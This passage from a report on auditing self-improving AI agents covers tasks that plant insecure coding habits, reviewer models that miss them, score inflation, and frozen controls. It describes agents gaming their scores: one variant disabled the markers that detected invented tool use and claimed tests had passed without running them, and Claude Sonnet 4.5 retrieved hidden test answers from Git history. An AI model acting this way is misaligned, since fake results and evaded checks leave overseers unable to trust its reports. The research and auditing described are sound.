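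As with direct weight edits, a checker can still reapply a saved edit to the parent and compare the result with the child, but a match doesn't show whether the edit was good. To test that, the checker could have an agent built on a different model make the same update several times, then measure how often each set of children shows a particular fault. This is much weaker than Wheeler's test because the checker has to know which fault to look for, and a small difference in rates might be due to chance. Wheeler accepts inexact matches only if the checker can show that the differences don't affect behaviour, which he calls extremely difficult when there is an adversary.

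The tasks also shape an agent's update. If they cause the fault, the second agent may pick it up too, and the two sets of children will agree. A checker therefore needs to vary the tasks as well as the builder.

### An insecure habit learned from misleading tasks

In September 2026, Roesner and Kohno made a comparison of this kind in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*. They tested whether misleading benchmark tasks could give a self-modifying agent an insecure coding habit that it would carry into ordinary work. The agents they tested were the Darwin Gödel Machine, Robeyns and colleagues' Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. The models' weights stayed fixed, so any lasting change had to be in the harness.

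The habit was to skip checking a website's certificate, the step that confirms a program has reached the right server. Code that skips the check still works, but someone between the program and the server can read or alter the traffic. Each agent evolved on either a misleading set of five tasks, where the habit raised the score, or a clean set of five, where it gave no advantage. Each evolved agent then solved ten ordinary held-out tasks three times, giving 30 solutions per agent. None of these tasks required or hinted at the habit.

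| Agent | Model | Insecure solutions after clean tasks (of 30) | Insecure solutions after misleading tasks (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 0 and 0 | 30 and 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No run reported | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 0 and 0 | 30 and 30 |
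| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No run reported | 30 (one run) |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | 30 and 30 |

None of the 240 solutions from the eight clean runs was insecure, so the models weren't writing insecure code by default. The affected agents also wrote insecure code for tasks unlike the benchmark, including in 10 to 15 of 15 solutions when fetching something from the web, such as a city's coordinates, was a minor part of a larger job.

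The result for the Darwin Gödel Machine needs a large qualification because Roesner and Kohno first had to change its prompt to encourage the kind of tool that would carry the fault. The original prompt calls for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials the agent never produced such a tool. An outsider who supplied only the benchmark could not have changed the prompt. SICA and Hyperagents required no such change, although the researchers did fix an answer-key leak in Hyperagents.

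Knowing which model an agent used wasn't enough to predict the outcome either. Sonnet 4.5 resisted writing insecure code in the altered Darwin Gödel Machine but wrote it every time in the other two agents. In one run with gpt-oss-120b, the agent created a tool that was insecure by default but never used it. A reviewer who found that tool in the files would be right to worry, but would need to run the agent to learn that its solutions were safe.

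These experiments show that the problem can occur but don't measure how often it would. Most settings had only two runs, the researchers had already set aside other faults that worked less well, and every task in the misleading set favored the same behavior. It is still unknown whether a few such tasks in a large ordinary benchmark would have any effect. Results varied more for a second fault, accepting signed data without checking the signature, with 15 to 43 insecure solutions out of 48.

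A fault can enter a lineage without an attacker. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that agents running on leading models often write, and later reuse, tools with security flaws.

### What further evolution removed

Unlike Thompson's compiler, Roesner and Kohno's agents had nothing that actively put a fault back, so one might expect their fault to disappear once the misleading tasks were gone. Roesner and Kohno took one affected agent of each kind and let it evolve further on four different sets of tasks.

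| Tasks used for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt (Qwen3.5-397B) | SICA (Qwen3.5-397B) | Hyperagents (Sonnet 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same misleading tasks | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Clean tasks | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| General security benchmark | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Tasks written with knowledge of the fault | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

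Clean tasks had no real effect because insecure code passes them as well as secure code does, so selection did not favor children without the fault. The result with the security benchmark is more surprising because the researchers had added a task about certificates to it. That task didn't mention secure web connections, and the agent solved it without using the faulty component about half the time. The fault came back on the held-out tasks, which did mention secure web connections.

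Only tasks aimed at this fault made a large difference, and even then a low count didn't always mean the fault was gone. The Darwin Gödel Machine wrote a second, secure tool but kept the old one and sometimes used it. SICA limited its faulty instruction to certain cases without deleting it. Only Hyperagents removed the instruction completely. Each combination had only one run, so the exact counts matter less than the gap between the last row and the others.

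Removing the original source of a fault may not fix it. In *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), three of six models stayed affected after the researchers removed planted entries from a shared tool library, because the agents had written their own copies.

### Model reviewers under pressure from the score

Unlike Thompson's fault, this one was visible as an explicit direction to skip the check in the affected agents' instructions or tool code. A programmer reviewing the diff for security problems would probably have caught it. But when an agent proposes dozens of changes a night, an operator will be tempted to have another model review them.

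SICA already has three language models with different instructions review each proposed change, but the faulty instruction got past them in every affected run. When the reviewers ran on Qwen3.5-397B, all three endorsed applying the instruction everywhere. They raised objections about complexity and testing but not about security. In the Sonnet 4.5 run, the agent that proposes changes noticed the problem, called it a "security anti-pattern" and suggested limiting the instruction. The reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction reached the final agent unchanged.

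Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer, also running on Qwen3.5-397B, and told it to veto anything that raised a security issue. In the first generation, the reviewer approved the change, reasoning that the insecure code would run only in test environments and that the agent would fail the tests without it. Half of the held-out solutions were then insecure. In the next generation, the reviewer objected that the proposal gave up security for a better score, and all the solutions were secure afterwards.

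The extra reviewer helped, but one generation late, and this was a single trial. An operator who puts each version straight into service would have been running the insecure one in the meantime. Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that the program enforces regardless of the benchmark score. That would stop a high score from overriding an objection, but it wouldn't help in cases like the first generation, where the reviewer didn't object.

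Using a different model as reviewer may not be enough to catch inherited faults. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, point out that models trained on similar data can share blind spots. Stricter review can also miss improvements. In the experiments of *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards on updates cut the rate of harmful ones from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the rate of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%.

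### Recording the tasks and feedback

A manifest of the affected agents would have accurately listed the new instruction's hash and parent, but not the tasks that had led the agent to write the instruction. A version record therefore has to cover the material that shaped each version as well as the version's parts. For agents like these, that material includes the tasks and scoring code, the logs and scores that the proposer received, and the reviewers' verdicts. Gong and colleagues similarly recommend linking each accepted update to its source, the evidence for it, whoever verified it, and everything that later depends on it.

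Hashes of the tasks show which versions used the same set, but as with prompts, the operator also has to keep the files. Keeping them is harder for an agent like MOSS, which learns from failures in real user sessions, because its feedback may contain personal data. Any user can also add to that feedback.

The record should include rejected candidates too, because an operator who keeps only the winner can't measure how selection affects risk. Gong and colleagues illustrate the measurement with an agent that proposes two changes, one leading to harmful actions in 10% of tests and the other in 30%. Picking at random would give an average of 20%. If the program always picks the second because it scores better on the benchmark, selection has added ten percentage points of risk.

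### Following a fault through the descendants

Suppose an auditor finds that version 3 acquired a fault from a set of tasks, and versions 4, 5 and 6 descend from it. All three need checking, even if version 6 has a perfect score, because later evolution may not have removed the fault. Version 7 descends from version 2 on a separate branch, but it evolved on the same tasks, so it may have learned the fault independently. An auditor who checked only the parent links would miss this, so the auditor also needs the record of tasks.

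Gong and colleagues advise quarantining or retesting the versions that might be affected, and distinguishing untested versions from those tested and found unaffected. Code that an affected version wrote for other people's programs remains insecure after the operator repairs the agent, so somebody has to trace that code too.

An ancestor's old passing score doesn't prove that it is safe to restore today. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models make small permission-checking programs more efficient. Some of the new versions saved the result of a permission check and reused it. This was safe until the researchers changed the rules so that permission could be withdrawn elsewhere without the program detecting it. In 22 of 48 histories, selection by the old scores kept an unsafe program in use, although the archive contained a correct one every time.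 When the researchers rescored the archive under the new rules, none of the selected programs was unsafe on the main tests, but 3 of the 48 still failed on new combinations of events.

The version a repair starts from can also affect the result. Across 42 failed programs, six generations of edits left 14 unsafe when they started from the failed version and one unsafe when they started from the original correct version. The advantage of starting from the correct version varied between models, and one model repaired every program either way. To restart from a sound ancestor, an operator needs a lineage that identifies it and has to test it under the current rules before running it.

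## Why an agent's own score overstates its improvement

The first evidence of how good a new or restored version is will usually be a benchmark score. In a self-update loop, that score normally comes from the selection set, the tasks used to decide which changes to keep. It tends to be too high even if nobody has made a mistake, because the best-scoring candidate also tends to be a lucky one. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

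### How luck gets into the score

The size of the effect depends on how many candidates compete and how many tasks they face, as Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out. In each round of their loop, a model proposes $K$ candidates, and the program scores them on the same $n$ tasks as the current version. For candidate $k$,

$$\hat\Delta_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k$$

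Here $\hat\Delta_k$ is the measured gain, the candidate's score minus the current version's score on those $n$ tasks. The true gain, $\Delta_k$, is the difference they would show over an unlimited supply of similar tasks. The error $c$ comes mainly from the current version's luck on these $n$ tasks, so it is the same for every candidate, while the error $\eta_k$ comes from the candidate's own luck.

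If nobody has used the tasks before, $c$ averages out to zero. The measured gain of the best-scoring candidate then exceeds its true gain, on average, by

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains within a round. Its square is $s^2 + e^2$, where $s$ is the spread of their true gains and $e$ the spread of their individual luck.
- $h^2 = s^2/\sigma^2$ is the share of that variation that reflects real differences between the candidates.
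- $\kappa_K$ is how far the best of $K$ random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

Suppose four candidates are all exactly as good as the current version. Any differences in their scores are then noise, so $h^2 = 0$ and $\sigma = e$. Suppose also that the noise specific to each candidate has a variance of 0.05 per task, which is roughly the case when any two candidates get different results on 10% of the tasks. With 16 tasks, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{0.05/16}$, or 0.056, and the overstatement is $0.056 \times 1.03$, or about 5.8 percentage points. With 256 tasks, 16 times as many, the overstatement falls only by a factor of four, to about 1.4 points.

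The winner's score is more trustworthy when the candidates really differ. If their true gains have a standard deviation of 5 points, then with 16 tasks $h^2$ is 0.44 and the overstatement falls to 4.3 points, because the winner looks 7.7 points better than the average candidate but is actually 3.4 points better.

The formula describes the best candidate before the program decides whether to accept it. Most loops accept it only if it appears to beat the current version, which makes the bias worse when most proposals are harmful. That was usually the case in Hu and Tang's experiments, where after the first round only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they came from, depending on the model and task. If a change lowers the true score by 5 points and is tested with noise that also has a standard deviation of 5 points, it will look like an improvement about one time in six. In those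 cases, the logged gain will average 2.6 points.

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved less on the full Polyglot benchmark than on the tasks that guided its search. Zhang and colleagues used 50 Polyglot tasks to guide the search, and the best agent scored 38.0% on them, compared with 14.0% for the original, a gain of 24 points. On the full benchmark, the same agent scored 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the original, a gain of 16.5 points. The full benchmark includes the tasks that guided the search, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks alone was probably a little smaller.

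### Twenty rounds on the same tasks

Most loops reuse one selection set for many rounds, which the formula doesn't cover, so Hu and Tang measured what happens over whole runs. In each run, one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, rewrote its own instructions for 20 rounds, with four candidates a round. Its job was to sort questions into 50 types (the TREC dataset), sort bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) or solve school maths problems (GSM8K). The researchers measured its real accuracy on a further 600 held-out tasks. They pre-registered the study, writing down their hypotheses and tests before the first run so that they couldn't choose the most flattering analysis afterwards.

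The table gives averages over eight runs, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 selection tasks | The same, 256 tasks | Real gain, 16 tasks | Real gain, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

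The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection tasks and by 1 to 5 points with 256. This reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. The clearest case of a false gain was also on Banking77, where the selection score rose by 12.5 points with 16 tasks while held-out accuracy didn't improve.

Newer models and more elaborate programs have the same problem. Hu and Tang gave GEPA, one of the two programs that rewrote the marked harnesses described earlier, a set of instructions that already worked well. With 16 selection tasks it reported gains of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, and the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. (GEPA's developers published results on separate test sets, so this isn't a criticism of their figures.)

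A larger selection set produced a better agent on TREC but not on GSM8K. GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16 tasks as with 256, because testing each candidate on fewer tasks let it try about ten times as many candidates. So a small selection set can be a sensible choice for finding improvements, even though its scores measure them poorly.

### Why stricter acceptance rules did not help

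One possible remedy is to accept a change only when the evidence for it is strong. Hu and Tang tested three such rules in full runs. The first required a gain that was statistically significant at the 5% level. The second chose the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third used an earlier run to estimate how good or bad proposals usually are, and set the threshold for acceptance accordingly.

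None of the alternative rules reliably beat the simple rule of keeping whatever scored higher. With 16 tasks, the split-set rule finished 1.6 points behind the simple rule in held-out accuracy, and the rule based on earlier data finished 2.1 points behind, though chance could explain either difference. The significance test did clearly worse on TREC, where it finished 7.4 points behind with the smaller model and 12.3 points behind with the larger one.

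Part of the reason is that sixteen tasks provide too little evidence to satisfy a strict rule. Across 32 runs, the simple rule accepted 69 changes and the significance test accepted three. Rejecting most changes is fine on Banking77, where few help, but on TREC the test also rejected large, real improvements. The test's 5% error rate doesn't apply here either, because it assumes a single candidate and fresh tasks, while the loop first picks the best of four candidates and reuses the tasks.

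The stricter rules did help with single decisions on fresh tasks. With 16 tasks, the average decision under the simple rule lowered real accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average decision under the rule based on earlier data raised it by 0.28. The latter rule did better mainly because it accepted changes in only 8% of decisions, compared with 44% under the simple rule, and more than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful.

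Over a whole run even this advantage disappeared, perhaps because of an effect that Hu and Tang call *lock-in*. Suppose the current version really solves 60% of tasks but scored 70% by luck. A candidate that really solves 64% will usually score lower and be rejected. Because candidates must beat the lucky score, the simple rule is already strict, and a stricter one mostly blocks real improvements. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it.

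Drawing new tasks every round would remove the lucky score. The researchers tried this in only one setting, with three runs. The loop accepted twice as many changes but ended with a smaller real gain, 14.4 points instead of 21.3.

Correcting the reported gain is easier than correcting the loop. The operator sets aside some tasks, never uses them for selection, and scores only the starting version and the current one on them. With 64 such tasks, this audit takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 20-round loop with 16 selection tasks uses on its candidates. In Hu and Tang's runs, the audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The average real gain was only 6.2 points, so a single audit of this size often can't distinguish a typical improvement from none. Measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred tasks. If the operator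 uses the audit to choose between versions, its tasks become part of the selection set and the bias returns.

These experiments covered only written instructions, on tasks with short answers. The problem is probably larger for agents that run programs, because the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Rong He estimated that in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, this luck could outweigh the average effect of an edit.

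### An unchanged model that seems to learn

Held-out tasks remove the bias from selection, but scores on them still vary from run to run. To measure this variation, the tester uses a *frozen control*, an unchanged version of the agent that goes through the same evaluation as the updated one, at the same stages. Any change in the control's score must be an artefact of the measurement.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, used a frozen control to audit self-training in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. They tracked individual problems because a rising average can hide lost abilities. The simplest method is to ask for one answer to each problem before training and one after, with the temperature at zero. When they tested the unchanged model twice this way on 200 maths problems, it appeared to lose the ability to solve 9 and gain the ability to solve 6. A researcher who saw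 the same result in a trained model might have concluded that training had removed more abilities than it added.

Most of these changes came from the effect of batching on rounding, described earlier. With 64 requests in progress at once, 16 of the 200 results changed between two passes, compared with 4 when the researchers sent one request at a time. To address this, they collected 128 answers to each problem and recorded a change only if the success rate crossed a band from 41% to 59%. By that measure, the unchanged model lost one problem and learned none.

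Claims that a model has learned something entirely new need more care. One published statistic counts a problem as "expanded" if the earlier version never solved it in 128 tries and the later version solves it at least once. Even when the model had not changed, 7 of 25 previously unsolved problems counted as expanded, all from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students.

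If an unchanged model solves a certain problem once in 200 tries on average, it has a 53% chance of failing all of the first 128 tries and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128. Nearly half of the problems like this that it failed the first time would therefore seem newly learned the second time. The self-trained models scored between 17% and 36% on this statistic, while the unchanged model scored between 0% and 36%, depending on which two evaluations the researchers compared.

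All seven false expansions rested on a single correct answer. Requiring two correct answers reduced the false rate to zero in this comparison, but not across other pairs of runs. Xu and colleagues had evaluated the untrained model eleven times, as the starting point of each experiment, which gave them 110 ordered pairs to compare. Under the two-answer rule, the false rate was 5.8% across those pairs and 13.6% in the worst pair. It came close to zero only when they required five correct answers, and the right number would differ on another benchmark. A tester who runs a frozen control only once can be misled by luck in the control itself. For this statistic, four evaluations of the unchanged model were too few, and the estimate stabilized only at about nine.

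### A test without a threshold

Xu and colleagues therefore stopped using a threshold and replaced it with a statistical test for each problem:

1. They pooled all eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 answers to every problem.
2. They compared the trained model's 128 answers with this pool using Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would put so many of the correct answers in the trained model's group.
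3. They adjusted for testing many problems at once, so that false alarms should make up no more than about 5% of the improvements they reported.

Suppose the untrained model solved a problem twice in 1,408 tries. If the trained model solves it once in 128, the probability of doing at least that well by chance is about 23%, so the result is weak evidence of improvement. If it solves the problem four times, the probability is about 0.06%. To check the test, the researchers held back each of the eleven evaluations of the untrained model in turn and treated it as if it came from a trained model. None showed an improvement on the test.

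They then compared self-training with distillation from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. The model trained itself in one of three ways: on its own answers that agreed with its majority vote, on its own answers that matched the known solution, or through reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement with the majority. All the methods used the same stream of problems.

Distillation and self-training differed most clearly on 22 AIME problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 tries. Distillation improved results on 8 to 11 of them in each run, and self-training on 0 to 2. This supports the view that self-training mainly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, while a teacher can add new abilities.

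The evidence is weaker for the 10 of the 22 problems that seemed completely out of reach because the pool contained no correct answers to them. Distillation improved 5 of these and self-training improved 2, a difference that chance could easily produce. The study also covers only three rounds of training on one model, so it can't rule out that longer training would do more.

The same audit found real losses. On 1,163 problems chosen because the model solved them only some of the time, two kinds of self-training lost 88 and 106 problems that the model had previously solved, compared with about 8 for the frozen control. The run that lost 106 also raised the model's average accuracy by 5.6 points, so the average alone would not have revealed the losses.

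A frozen control can't detect a measurement fault that affects only the changed version. The distilled model picked up its teacher's long-winded style, and in one set of tests the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. Those answers counted as wrong, which made the most effective method look like the most destructive one. An agent that becomes more thorough could likewise score too low if the test has a time limit.

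### When the agent games the test

Comparison with a frozen control will not detect *reward hacking*, in which a version scores well without doing the task, because its higher score is a real and repeatable difference. Reward hacking often begins in training, where a model can settle on an unintended solution that earns a high reward. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that evaluators of capable models increasingly have to look for loopholes that allow this in their own tasks.

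The Darwin Gödel Machine produced an example in a side experiment. During long tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues used the system to try to evolve an agent that didn't do this.

To detect invented tool use, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. A model imitating earlier log entries would copy the markers into its own text, where the scoring program looked for them. On each task, an agent earned up to one point for avoiding invented tool use and, once it had done that, up to one more for using real tools in every call. Its final score was the average over three tasks.

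One variant reached 1.67 without gaming the score, after earlier versions in its line had tried measures such as deleting invented results from the model's output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had replaced the markers with a differently formatted record, so the scoring program could no longer find them and the model could keep inventing results. The agent did this despite instructions not to change the markers, and even though the researchers had hidden the scoring functions from it. In other runs, where it could see those functions, it gamed the score more often.

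A larger selection set reduces the winner's curse, but it would not have helped here, because this variant would have had a perfect score even on three thousand tasks. A loop that selected by score would have chosen it over the legitimate one. The change is visible in the diff, but a code comment describes it as a switch to a "structured format", so a reviewer who didn't know how the detection worked could easily have taken it for tidying up.

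The Hyperagents test exposed its own answers. For each programming task, the agent received a Git repository reset to a point before the solution existed. The repository's history still contained the hidden tests and the reference solution, and ordinary Git commands could retrieve them. Roesner and Kohno discovered the leak when they saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieving them. They found the same leak in the original Darwin Gödel Machine and fixed both systems by removing the history. The Hyperagents developers confirmed the problem and the fix.

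The leak may not have affected any published result, because the original experiments on these tasks used older models, which may never have searched the history. But if an operator replaces a model that doesn't search the history with a newer one that does, the score will rise in the same harness on the same tasks, and some of that gain will come from answers found there.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sort such flaws into eight recurring patterns in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* They argue that designers should build benchmarks to resist attack from the start. Their system, BenchJack, uses coding agents to search a benchmark for loopholes before anyone relies on it.

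Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents programming problems that they could easily game by writing the expected answers into their code or editing the test files. A language model that judged the agents' work was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating. Adding hidden test cases to each problem improved detection only slightly. An operator should therefore have someone, or at least another model, examine how an agent got its score.

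Current agents differ widely in how often they cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates from 25 scenarios, which the safety company Gray Swan published in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%. At the other end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

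These rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That is nearly three times Gray Swan's figure, but it was still the lowest rate of any model on CheatBench. The next lowest was Muse Spark 1.3's, at 39%. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. The Darwin Gödel Machine variant that removed the markers did so despite an instruction of that kind.

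Even a low rate of cheating matters in a self-update loop, because one successful cheat among many candidates may be enough to distort the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main runs produced 80 candidates each. If each candidate had a 0.8% chance of gaming its score, the chance that at least one did so would be 47%, and at 4.1% it would be more than 95%. Gray Swan measured cheating per test run, not per candidate, so these figures only illustrate the scale. The loop would tend to select a candidate that had gamed its score as a parent, and its descendants could inherit the trick. An operator who can't examine 80 sets of logs should at least examine those of the winner and its ancestors.

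## What independent tests of self-improvement have found

Even if nobody has gamed the score, an operator may not know whether the winning agent is better than the one it came from. In the autumn of 2026, several research groups tested this with repeated runs, unchanged agents and tasks not used in the updates. They all kept the model's weights fixed, so the agents could change only their harness or memory. Many of the gains were small, uneven or impossible to tell from luck, but some agents got much better at tasks they had never seen.

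### How many runs a comparison needs

The largest of these studies, *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), covers seven published update methods, six models and four benchmarks, though not in every combination. The team ran each method at least eight times in every setting they covered and tested each resulting version at least eight times, for a total of 1,030 update runs and over 2.1 million attempts at test tasks.

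The repeated runs and tests separate two kinds of variation. Evaluation noise, $\sigma$, is how much the score of one finished version varies between tests. Run-to-run variation, $\tau$, is how much the true quality of the finished version varies between runs of the same method. A score from one run tested once includes both, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$. The median of this combined standard deviation was 1.7 percentage points on SpreadsheetBench, where agents edit spreadsheets, and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench, where they do technical jobs from the command line.

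Showing that one method really beats another by a margin of $\Delta$ takes

$$N \ge 2\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta}}{\Delta}\right)^2 (\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$$

runs of each method. At the 5% and 80% levels used earlier for border inputs, the two $z$ values add up to 2.80. For a margin of 3.4 points on Terminal-Bench, the formula gives $2 \times (2.80/3.4)^2 \times 4.1^2$, or 22.8, so a researcher would need 23 runs of each method.

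Zeng and colleagues chose 3.4 points because that was the median claimed lead of new methods over their strongest competitor, across 171 results in nine papers. None of those results included a variance estimate, and only six averaged more than one run. With one run per method, a researcher comparing the four methods that rewrite only text would identify the best one 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench and between 51% and 73% of the time on the other three benchmarks. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

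Testing each finished version more can reduce the number of runs needed. On Terminal-Bench, where most of the variation is evaluation noise, it would cut the number from 23 to about three. On ALFWorld, the household text game, the versions themselves differ more from run to run, so even unlimited testing would only cut the number from 19 to about nine.

An auditor usually needs to know only whether this version outperforms its parent. Both versions already exist, so $\tau$ drops out of the formula. If $\sigma$ is 4 points, detecting a gain of 3.4 points takes about 22 evaluations of each version. On the 53 Terminal-Bench tasks that Zeng and colleagues held out, that is nearly 1,200 attempts per version. An operator might run that many before a major release but not after every nightly update.

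### Large gains that one sentence reproduced

Some published gains are between 10 and 40 points, far too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest ones on twelve benchmarks. They read the text that the update methods had produced, picked the one-sentence instruction that seemed most responsible for the gain, and added only that to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, this recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

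In most cases the added sentence helped the agent fit a quirk of the scoring. On SpreadsheetBench, the grader that came with one update method read formulas without calculating them, so it treated a correct formula as an empty cell. The updated agents had learned to write plain numbers instead. With the small model GPT-5.4 nano, the update raised the score from 33.5% to 64.6%, but adding one sentence telling the original agent never to write formulas raised it to 62.5%. Once the researchers repaired the grader, the original agent scored 58.0% and the updated agent 64.7%, so most of the earlier gap between them had come from the grader's fault.

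Another benchmark, LiveMathematicianBench, asks multiple-choice questions about recent theorems. Some questions include an option stating that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. That option was the right answer to all 85 questions that included it. The updated agents learned to choose it, but did no better than before on the other questions.

After repairs of this kind, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Neither a held-out set nor a frozen control would have exposed the problem, because the same faulty grader scores both. Finding it requires someone to read the answers that the grader marked wrong.

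The audit covered the largest gains, so it doesn't show what share of ordinary gains come from scoring quirks. The researchers also chose each sentence after reading the updated text. Their result shows that one sentence was usually enough, but it doesn't show that the rest of the text was useless. Some gains survived the repairs, including 5.5 to 7.6 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. The updated agents had become better at finding those articles.

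### Better candidates that the score did not pick out

Zeng and colleagues argue that when update loops stall, the cause is poor selection rather than a lack of good proposals. They had a model study 10 Terminal-Bench tasks and write 100 skills, then tested each skill 16 times on each of 10 other tasks. The skills averaged a 49.2% success rate, but picking the best skill for each task raised the estimate to 61.8%.

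Most of that rise is the winner's curse. The same calculation gives 58.4% for 100 equally good skills, which leaves 3.4 points as evidence that some skills really were better. That remainder depends on a statistical assumption about how much skills can differ, and under one alternative setting it shrank to 2.2 points, which is not clearly more than luck. So there is reasonable evidence that some candidates helped, though only modestly.

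The evidence about selection is stronger. Using a different set of 100 skills, the researchers found that a score from one attempt picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Language models that read the full logs picked the better skill between 45.4% and 49.0% of the time. In 16 complete runs of two update methods, GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, the runs' own records showed average gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points by the end. When the researchers retested the same versions with eight attempts per task, the average change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

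These trials used one benchmark and at most two models. A single pass or fail is also unlikely to correctly rank skills that differ by a few points. Selection did work in Hu and Tang's question-sorting experiments, probably because the good rewrites were much better than the bad ones.

### Small and uneven gains

A smaller study, *Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), measured the noise in its own results by giving an unchanged agent the same 40 held-out coding tasks four times. With the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, the agent's score moved by 7.5, 5.0 and 12.5 points in three repetitions of the experiment, a range the researchers called the noise band. They then tried three update methods, subtracted the unchanged agent's gain or loss from the updated agent's, and counted an improvement only if the difference was larger than the band.

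Seven of the nine DeepSeek runs passed this test, but only three of the 15 comparable runs with the other two models, GLM and MiniMax, did. No method beat its band in every repetition on all three models. The researchers set aside three more runs because their starting scores were too far from the unchanged agent's. One of these seemed to beat the unchanged agent by 70 points, but it had started at 5%, while the unchanged agent had started at 72.5%.

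The DeepSeek result is also weaker than it looks. The unchanged agent's score happened to fall in all three repetitions, by 2.5 to 10 points, so an updated agent could pass by solving only one or two more of the 40 tasks. On separate sets of office and manufacturing tasks, none of the DeepSeek runs beat its band.

Agents may also learn something real that doesn't help with the next problem. In *RecurSciBench*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) had each of four self-improving systems practise separately on six collections of scientific data problems, which produced 24 updated agents. On 20 new modelling tasks, the average change in score ranged from −3.34% to +2.62%, and half of the changes were negative. Every updated agent did worse than its original on at least eight of the 20 tasks.

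One system, EvoScientist, improved with all six collections, and another, SIA-H, got worse with all six. This doesn't show that EvoScientist learns better, because all six results for a system rely on the same measurement of its original agent. If that measurement was low by chance, all six would look like improvements, and most of the changes are small enough for this to matter.

Some of the losses have a clear cause. During practice, the HyperAgents system found that complex statistical models had looked more accurate than they were, so it saved a rule to submit the simplest of several nearly tied models. A later task was to predict carbon dioxide flux in an unseen year from the weather. Because there were only three years of data for comparing models, the rule applied, and in two of three runs the agent submitted a historical average that ignored the weather. All three runs scored below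 every run of the original agent. The rule was sensible for the practice tasks, but the agent had not saved the conditions under which it held.

An agent's average success rate can rise while it loses abilities that somebody relies on. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied four update methods to two harnesses, MiniSWE and Codex, on 97 banking customer-service tasks and 89 command-line tasks. They tested each of the 16 resulting agents eight times and counted a task as covered if the agent solved it at least once. The average success rate rose for 11 of the agents, but all 16 gained coverage of some tasks and lost coverage of others.

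| Update method and harness | Tasks | Change in success rate (points) | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Change in running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE, MiniSWE | Banking | +5.4 | 15 | 4 | +15% |
| HyperAgents, MiniSWE | Banking | +5.2 | 13 | 10 | +6% |
| AHE, MiniSWE | Command line | +4.4 | 4 | 3 | −18% |
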